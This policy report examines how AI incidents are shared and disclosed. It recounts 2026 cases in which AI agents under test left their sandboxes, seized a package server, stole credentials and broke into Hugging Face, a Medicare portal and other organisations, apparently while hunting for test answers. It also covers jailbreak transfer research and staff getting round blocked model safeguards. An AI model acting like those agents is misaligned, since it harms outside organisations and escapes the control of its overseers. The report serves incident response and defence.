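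According to the Rendon Group's report, the Conficker Working Group's biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the infected machines, and its biggest failure was not cleaning those machines (iTnews, *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*). Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the blocking had worked (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). But millions of computers were still infected when the report came out in January 2011 (Dark Reading, *Combating Conficker*, 2011).

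Blocking the domains required a limited number of organisations to cooperate. The *Conficker Summary and Review* from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, lists trust among those organisations as a critical element. Millions of owners outside the group had to act to clean the infected machines, and many of them probably did not know their machines were infected. The worm also switched off Windows updates and antivirus software, which would have been the easiest way to reach them.

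The harm that the blocking prevented is hard to estimate, because nobody identified the worm's author and so nobody knows what he or she would have done with the infected machines. The blocking was also incomplete, since somebody could apparently still reach at least some of those machines. According to ICANN's chronology, by March 2009 a new version of the worm had begun to use a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines contact one another directly, and on 1 April another version became active on machines that were already infected.

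Participants thought the government contributed little. One told the Rendon Group that the government's participation amounted to "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" (Route Fifty, 2011). Others complained that information went to the government and little came back. Companies can choose whether to keep talking to an agency like that, and many would presumably stop.

### Why prevented harm is so hard to measure

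None of these studies compares ISAC members with similar companies that didn't join. Even that comparison could easily mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose that membership has no effect on security, and that each year 3% of companies with strong security teams and 9% of those with weak teams have a serious breach. If 80% of members but only 20% of non-members have strong teams, 4.2% of members would have a serious breach each year, little more than half the 7.8% rate among non-members.

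Comparing members with non-members can also make membership look less useful than it is. A company may join because it has just had a breach and expects another. Members may also detect more break-ins because the alerts tell them what to look for, so they would report more breaches than non-members even if they had fewer. And if an attacker abandons a method after hearing that one bank has warned the others, non-members benefit too, which narrows the difference between the two groups.

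Even a researcher who could see inside a member's systems would have trouble telling whether sharing had prevented harm. The second bank's log might record that its filter blocked the domain at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, but not whether the clerk would have opened the attachment, whether the antivirus software would have caught the program, or whether the attacker would have tried to steal anything from that bank.

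An ISAC could learn more by running an experiment in which it sends alerts about minor threats to a random half of its members a day before the rest, then compares how many machines in each half became infected. Members would be unlikely to accept this for serious threats, where the answer matters most. Researchers could instead study sudden changes in sharing, but some changes would produce misleading comparisons. For example, when MS-ISAC began charging fees in 2025, the towns that left were probably poorer than those that stayed, and may already have had weaker security.

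The collapse of AIS in 2022 may have been a better opportunity to measure the effect of sharing. Most of the indicators disappeared when one agency left, apparently for reasons unrelated to the other participants' security. If those indicators had been preventing many break-ins, break-ins should then have risen more among participants that relied on them than among similar organisations that had never used them. Checking this would require incident records from both groups for the years before and after. The 2025 audit counts the indicators and participants in each year, but not the break-ins.

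## How do AI incidents differ from ordinary computer incidents?

A warning about an ordinary computer incident usually includes a specific action to take, such as blocking a domain or installing an update. A response team can check the warning by repeating the attack on a test machine, and it generally knows which company has to fix the product. AI incidents vary more. A flaw in the software around a model is much like any other software flaw, but it is less obvious what a developer should do after learning that a rival's model can help someone grow a pathogen.

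The table compares an ordinary software flaw with five kinds of AI incident. The entries are judgements, and individual cases will differ.

| | Can others reproduce it? | Does it affect several developers? | Is there a patch? | Who is the vendor? | Could a warning do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually | Yes, if they use the same component | Usually | The software's maker | Yes, until users install the patch |
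| Jailbreak | Often only on some attempts | Often | In part, since a new wording may get past it | The model's developer, and perhaps the company whose product uses the model | Yes, because the prompt is the attack |
| Model theft | Perhaps the way in | The same thief may try others | Closing the way in doesn't recover the weights | Nobody, since the developer is the victim | Little, beyond embarrassment |
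| Distillation | Others can look for the same accounts and query patterns | Yes, if the copier queries several models | No, though the developer can block accounts | Nobody, since the developer is the victim | It may tell the copier how to avoid detection |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, with the same tests and enough effort | Probably, once rivals' models are about as good | Safeguards can restrict its use | The model's developer | Yes, if it explains how to use the capability |
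| Agent acting outside its permission | Rarely in full | Apparently | For the route it took, but changing its behaviour takes more | Often several companies | The method may be dangerous to share, but the bare fact usually isn't |

A model's output is usually partly random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works 10% of the time, a developer that tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time. The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. To be equally confident that a new safeguard has cut the success rate below 1%, it would need about 300 attempts without a success. A useful report therefore gives the success rate, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model, since the developer may have changed the model since the tests.

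Jailbreaks and prompt injections often work on several developers' models, which is a good reason to share them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of them (about 3%) succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) partly explains why jailbreaks transfer between models. The researchers tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 models with downloadable weights and found that jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented ordinary text in similar ways internally. Transfer also increased when the researchers trained one model on another's harmless answers, so a company that distils a rival's model may copy some of its weaknesses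 too. The models in both experiments are older than today's, and a safeguard outside the model may now stop an attack that the model alone would not.

It is often unclear who should receive a warning. After the break-in by Alder's agent, no single vendor could have fixed everything. The maker of the package server needed to know about the leak, the freight company about the stolen password, and Birch about both the leak and the agent's behaviour. After a theft or a distillation campaign, the developer has nobody to ask for a fix, and the other developers the culprit may target next most need the warning.

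Coordinated disclosure works less well for a dangerous capability, because there may never be a patch to wait for. It fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't update other people's copies. In these cases the sender can leave out the method and say only what the model can do, but recipients then have to trust the claim or spend money testing it themselves.

### Fitting AI flaws into existing processes

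In November 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). CERT/CC was already coordinating the disclosure of a flaw called LeftoverLocals. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits had found that some graphics chips left data in memory where another program could read it, including parts of a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC brought the chip makers together from September 2023, and the researchers published in January 2024. This took longer than the usual 45 days, but the ordinary process worked because the chip makers could be identified and could write patches.

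Jailbreaks fit the usual process for handling software vulnerabilities less well. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a Vulnerability Note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It could do a coordinator's job of contacting all the companies and publishing a single warning. But the companies run their chatbots on their own servers, so customers had no update to install, and outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether a change had solved the problem or only blocked one wording.

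MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems with case studies. Companies can use its entries to describe incidents in the same terms. In October 2024 MITRE also started a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised accounts of AI incidents. ATLAS describes what an adversary wants and does, which suits theft or prompt injection. It is harder to apply to an agent that attacks something without being told to. The victim can still use ATLAS to record what the agent did, but the developer also has to explain why the agent did it.

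*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a process for reporting a wider range of problems, which it calls "flaws". A flaw is any condition in a system that leads to undesirable effects or breaks the system's policies, so the term covers safety problems as well as security holes. The proposal includes a standard report form, disclosure programmes at each developer with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone the flaw may affect. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak works on five chatbots would then file one report instead of looking up five addresses and five sets of rules.

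This would help most with jailbreaks and biased or unsafe answers, which outsiders can find by using the product. It would help less when an agent misbehaves inside a company's test network, because outsiders learn of that only if the company notices and tells them. Passing a report to everyone affected is also risky if it contains a working attack, so the infrastructure would need rules about who gets which part.

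Specialists seem to think sharing deserves more attention. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Among priorities for AI security, the participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and playbooks for incident response third in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are the opinions of a small group, and the paper discloses that several of its contributors work for companies that sell related services.

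### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in a closed network with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in late May 2026 an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a package server, responders found that agents had taken control of the server.

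OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet through the same product. From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test.

The ordinary process worked well for JFrog. OpenAI told it about the first flaw within about a day, and by 28 July JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws with CVE numbers (Willison 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). But patching a flaw didn't make the agents less likely to look for the next one. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. That is encouraging,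 although OpenAI made the measurement itself, on a test it already knew about.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, and that the company didn't know which model the system used and had told law enforcement. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI.

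Hugging Face also faced a problem that was probably new to most response teams. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to a model with downloadable weights that they could run themselves. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders. An incident body could arrange such access before an incident occurs.

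On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk. Both dates are several days before either company realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July. A week later it said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the owners directly.

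Other organisations passed the news on fairly quickly. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, followed on 27 July. The same day, GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), was advising care with AI agents in light of the incident. At the time, nobody in Australia knew that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website more than five weeks earlier.

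OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for the period between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Public information about the earlier signals, including the decision on 27 June not to stop the run, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

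### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), the model got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached patient records. The agency's own systems did not detect the intrusion.

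Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through emails that the government has since tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of old test runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day and opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September.

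Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told ASD the same day, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Services Australia didn't contact the company for details until 22 September.

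The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), also lists activity involving three other Australian bodies, most of it much less serious.

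### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has had incidents as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). At least three months therefore passed between the earliest incident and the public disclosure, although the organisations may have heard sooner.

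According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* in The Insider, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies while Google was testing it in May, and Google is at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Agents from at least three companies had thus left their tests or exceeded their limits between April and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so this looks like a problem that developers share.

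### Which delays could a sharing body have shortened?

The table covers the two OpenAI incidents with a documented date for each step. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, which makes the delay 83 days. The usual figure of 84 days comes from counting from 18 June in UTC to 10 September in Australian time.

| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert, 27 June | First intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
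| Hugging Face | First intrusion, 11 July | Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Public notice, 16 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Medicare | Intrusion, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare | Internal record, 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Medicare | Email, 10 September | AI Safety Institute and other central bodies hear, about 19 September | 9 days |

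A sharing body could most easily have shortened the four days before OpenAI traced the attack. Hugging Face's public notice contained no addresses or server names that another company could search for. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server by 16 July and sent it to a trusted group that included OpenAI, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it within hours. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI's agents were still running, and on 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's network.

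The 14 days before the intrusion were different because OpenAI already had the alert, but its on-call staff lacked a reason to take it seriously. An account from Anthropic or Google of their agents leaving tests in April or May might have given them one, if either company had noticed by then. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed more than a year earlier to share information, so the lack of a channel for sharing was probably not the main obstacle.

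Most of the Medicare delay also came before OpenAI knew about the breach, though a warning from another company might have prompted it to search its old logs sooner. OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI's first public notice, which may be a coincidence. If news of one incident does lead companies to discover others, a private warning in May or June could have saved several weeks.

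The last nine days were an ordinary failure of contacts, which FIRST and the national response teams exist to prevent. A developer with a directory of national teams could have called someone on duty at ASD, and ASD could have told Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute the same day. This would have needed no new research and very little money.

The 29 days or more in between depended on OpenAI, which knew about the breach and wanted to finish its investigation first. A sharing body could promote a norm of early, incomplete notice and provide a template for it, but a company may also have legal reasons to wait. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A jury convicted Robert Morris under that law for his worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Australia's taskforce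 is also considering whether anyone committed an offence. Nothing published suggests that fear of prosecution caused the delay, but a developer's lawyers will consider that risk in future incidents.

Australia plans to penalise developers that do not "rapidly" notify the government of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Faster notices will contain more mistakes, so somebody has to send corrections and make sure they arrive. Even after four weeks, OpenAI reported in an email of 10 September that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Services Australia needed that information to decide which passwords and keys to change.

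## What have AI companies set up among themselves?

The companies whose AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in the spring of 2026 had agreed a year earlier to share information about AI risks. They signed the agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, a much larger group of companies proposed a second information exchange, and three of the Forum's members began planning a standards body.

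### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum dates from July 2023, and its founders asked it to create secure ways to share information about AI safety. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, reports that all the members had signed the agreement. The Forum had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed.

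In the meantime, the Forum had arranged briefings for researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats. This was easier because the two companies had chosen to make the material public, so a leak would have done them little harm. The agreement goes further because it covers information that a company may never publish, provided it belongs to one of three categories.

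| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Who the attackers are, how they get in, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

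The third category is the most ambitious. The earlier reading of the 2015 Act suggested that US law gives little protection to a company that tells a rival what its model can do, so members who share this information probably depend on whatever protection their agreement provides.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026, members may use the information they receive for nine purposes: improving threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, model evaluations and safety research; making model development safer; finding flaws in their own systems; writing internal safety policies; and planning responses to incidents. Suppose one member, Alder, finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a pathogen, and sends the prompts to another, Birch. Birch may add the prompts to its tests, generate similar ones to train its own model to refuse, and search its logs for anyone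 who has tried them, but it may not use them to persuade a customer that Alder's product is unsafe.

None of the nine purposes is to warn anyone outside the group. Birch would apparently need Alder's permission to tell a small developer whose model probably has the same weakness. The purpose on incidents covers working out procedures "in advance", so the agreement would help Birch write a better plan but doesn't provide for the two companies to handle a live incident together.

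The Forum says in general terms that its legal and technical arrangements let members exchange information securely and confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It hasn't said publicly whether a lawyer checks each message, whether recipients learn who sent it, or what happens to a member that misuses the information. The agreement is voluntary, and nothing in the Forum's public accounts suggests that members have to share anything. Free riding would therefore be easy, although with only six members the others might notice.

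### What the members exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reports that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions about biology or hacking that a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

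These results are self-reported, and the Forum gives no counts. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or which improvements followed. A count proves little on its own, as CISA's statistics for its indicator exchange showed, but auditors could at least use those statistics to discover that the exchange depended on a single supplier. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, how many members contributed, how long warnings took to arrive and how often recipients changed something as a result. These figures would not reveal a jailbreak or embarrass a particular company.

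There is better evidence that members use the channel for one commercial problem: distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service.

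The theory of sharing would predict this exchange. When a competitor copies a company's model, that company bears most of the loss. The same competitor may also query all three companies' models, so each can benefit from the others' records. Companies have less incentive to share when a jailbreak or an escaped agent mainly harms other people.

Distillation also raises doubts about how narrow the agreement is. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports the companies' concern that imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security. The concern is reasonable, particularly if a copy lacks the original's safeguards. But the copies are also cheaper competitors, so a joint effort by three leading companies to stop them will draw more antitrust scrutiny than sharing jailbreaks would.

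### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share open tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. The alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August, one week after forming, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

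The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes how the exchange would work. A company would report an AI security incident or near miss in confidence. The exchange would make sure affected organisations heard about it, and participants would analyse what had failed, both in the model and in the tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers around it. If a failure kept recurring, SAFE would publish advice on how to prevent it, perhaps with a test or a detection rule that others could run. Its governing body would represent different parts of the industry so that no single vendor controlled the findings.

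After the break-in at the freight company, for example, Alder would report the leaking package server, the stolen password and the slow monitor. If two other developers had also reported slow monitors, SAFE could see that the problem was common, which no single company would have had enough cases to tell. It could then publish a test of how quickly a monitor reacts when an agent leaves its network.

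Near misses may be the most useful incidents to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, though other companies running similar systems need to know about it.

The draft sets deadlines, which the Forum's published rules do not. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion internally by 12 August. Four business days from then would have put the report to the exchange at 18 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the 72-hour deadline is for notifying customers,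 and neither Services Australia in this incident nor Alder's freight company was a customer. The draft's general principle of prompt notice covers both, but they may need a firm deadline more than customers do, because they have no contract with the developer.

The 30-day deadline might also discourage reports, because a company that filed in confidence would have to publish an account within that time, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious lawyer could use that exception to delay publication in almost every case.

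The Linux Foundation offers NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of voluntary, confidential reporting. Under certain conditions, the US aviation regulator won't penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation to NASA. SAFE can't offer the same protection on its own, because it can promise not to blame a developer but can't make that promise for a regulator, a prosecutor or the owner of a hacked server.

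SAFE seems to have made little visible progress since August. On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies for membership, but it mentions no exchange of incident reports.

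The alliance already had more than 120 members in August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Forum. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance, and they are the four large developers known to have had agents break into real systems. Hugging Face could send SAFE the name of a server that had attacked it, but the developer most likely to recognise the name might not be a member.

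OpenAI doesn't seem to object to collective action in general. Tech.eu cites an earlier TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats. The alliance's politics may be part of the problem. The alliance argues on its website that open models are fundamental to secure AI, and Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told the audience in Prague that the company was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about regulation. A developer that keeps its models closed might hesitate to report its failures to a group that campaigns for open ones, even if SAFE's own governance were neutral. Weatherford acknowledged that members would ask whether sharing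 was best for their company.

### A planned standards body

OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies were modelling it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

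SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Common norms would help any information exchange by making cases easier to compare. For example, Alder and Birch could both record the model version, how the model got out of the test and how long it took to detect. But somebody would still have to receive the reports and pass on warnings, and it isn't clear that SAFA would do either.

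The planned first round of assessments would leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. 李 reports a concern that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly those that release open models. 李 also cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to answer public concern.

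### Using the organisations that already exist

IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for the information technology industry, made a similar objection a year earlier. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a federal AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* replied that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and exchanges information with other industries' centres through the National Council of ISACs. The government can already use these channels to send warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

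IT-ISAC is probably right that attacks carried out with AI don't require a new centre, though it has an obvious interest in not having a rival. A hospital that receives a convincing fake invoice needs to know about the invoice whether or not a language model wrote it, and the health sector's ISAC already knows how hospitals work. A new centre would have to build the same contacts and would send the hospital a second set of alerts to read.

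The argument doesn't extend to everything that people call AI security. Analysts who specialise in malware may not know how to handle a jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts, and a finding that a model can help grow pathogens has little to do with the networks of an ISAC's members. After an agent's intrusion, an existing ISAC could circulate the flaw in the package server, but it would probably need new staff to analyse why the agent looked for a way out.

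The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, works on preventing such flaws. One of its workstreams deals with the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools that go into an AI system. helpwanted-dev's *Repository for CoSAI Workstream 1, Software Supply Chain Security for AI Systems* lists tasks open to volunteers in June 2025, including drafting a proposal for a standard, secure supply chain for AI development tools. Such guidance could have led Alder to choose a safer package server, but Birch would not have learned from it on Wednesday that the server was leaking.

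A private organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is separate from the federal project. It launched in October 2025 at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, within the International Association of Certified ISAOs. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), describes it as a "globally trusted platform" with security tools that run around the clock, though a newly launched platform can hardly have earned global trust. The release names the organisation's executive director and two former Homeland Security officials who would speak at a free webinar, but no member companies. Because the two projects share a name, a company with an urgent incident would need to check which AI-ISAC it is contacting.

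| | Members | Scope | Obligation to share | Access for outsiders | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | None | None yet, though it plans a pilot with other frontier developers | General progress reports without counts |
| SAFE (proposed) | Open to members of an alliance of more than 100 organisations | AI security incidents and near misses | Expected, with deadlines | Notice to those affected | A draft, with advice and tests to follow |
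| Coalition for Secure AI | Technology companies | Secure development of AI software | No duty to report incidents in its supply-chain work | Volunteers can contribute to some work | Technical guidance |
| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | All cyber threats, including those that use AI | Voluntary | Through other ISACs | Mostly for members |
| AI-ISAC (private) | None named at launch | AI threats and security practice | None announced | Organisations can ask to join | A launch webinar |

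### Who is left out

The Forum's members are among the richest companies in the world, and most of those who suffer from an AI failure are not members. Hugging Face and Services Australia were outside the Forum when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems. A hospital that runs its appointment system on Alder's model is also outside it, and won't learn that Birch has known for a month how to get past the model's safeguards. Small developers don't have the members' collection of jailbreaks, so their models are likely to be easier to misuse.

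Somebody who wants help growing a pathogen needs only one capable model that will answer, so if six models are well defended, that person may turn to a seventh that isn't. This is Varian's weakest-link case, so the developers of the six have a reason to help the seventh developer improve its defenses. That reason applies only if the seventh model is capable enough to be dangerous, but more developers will reach that level over time.

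The usual reply is that a small group can be more candid. The Forum argues that its narrow scope brings together the teams building the defences and gives them information they can use. The stronger reason for keeping the group small is the risk of leaks. At the earlier example's 5% risk per recipient, the chance of at least one leak is 23% when a member tells the other five, and above 99% in an alliance of 120. A working jailbreak with no known fix shouldn't go to 120 companies. Even the alliance vets its applicants because, as Weatherford put it, there are some organisations "you may not want to be part of this".

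Although a small membership makes candour possible, there is little public evidence that the Forum's members have been candid about their most serious incidents. The Forum has not published anything showing whether Google or Anthropic had told OpenAI, before the attack on Hugging Face, about break-ins by their own agents.

The Forum could also keep jailbreaks and capability findings among a few companies and share the rest more widely, provided its rules allowed members to use information for that purpose. Most outsiders don't need the same information as its six members. The freight company needs a telephone call telling it which password to change and what the agent touched. The hospital needs to know that a safeguard has failed and what to switch off until it works again. A small developer needs a test and a fix, and may never need to know which company found the problem. FS-ISAC gives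 thousands of firms edited warnings like these while keeping its sources anonymous.

The Forum has been promising to widen access since March 2025, when it said it looked forward to working with the "broader frontier AI ecosystem". In February 2026 it said it intended to run a pilot with other frontier developers, and in May it was still "working to expand". Its announcements don't explain how it will choose the newcomers, whereas FIRST tells candidates in advance what they must show and who will vote on their applications. The Forum needs such rules more than FIRST does, because its members will decide which of their competitors get help.

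## What have governments set up, and what must be reported to them?

Governments can reach people whom the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. Most have a national response team and contacts in hospitals and power companies, and they can require companies by law to report what they know. US federal agencies have mostly set up voluntary channels, and the busiest new one handles software flaws that AI finds rather than harm that AI causes. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents.

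### A playbook and a plan

In January 2025 the US cyber agency CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it works with companies on cyber defence. The playbook guides partners on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems (CISA, 2025). It also explains how that information is protected and what CISA does after receiving it. The playbook would help Alder, the developer in the invented case, if it had already decided to call CISA about its leaking package server, but would be less useful to a developer that saw no reason to call.

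The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a federal AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish it. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he didn't know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center doesn't seem to have launched by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan.

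When the banks set up their own ISAC in 1999, they knew who its members would be. It is less clear who would join a federal AI-ISAC. Hospitals and power companies already have their own centres, as IT-ISAC pointed out, and the large developers have the Frontier Model Forum. A federal AI-ISAC would probably be most useful for sharing information between these two groups, because neither existing channel is designed for telling a hospital that a developer's safeguard has failed.

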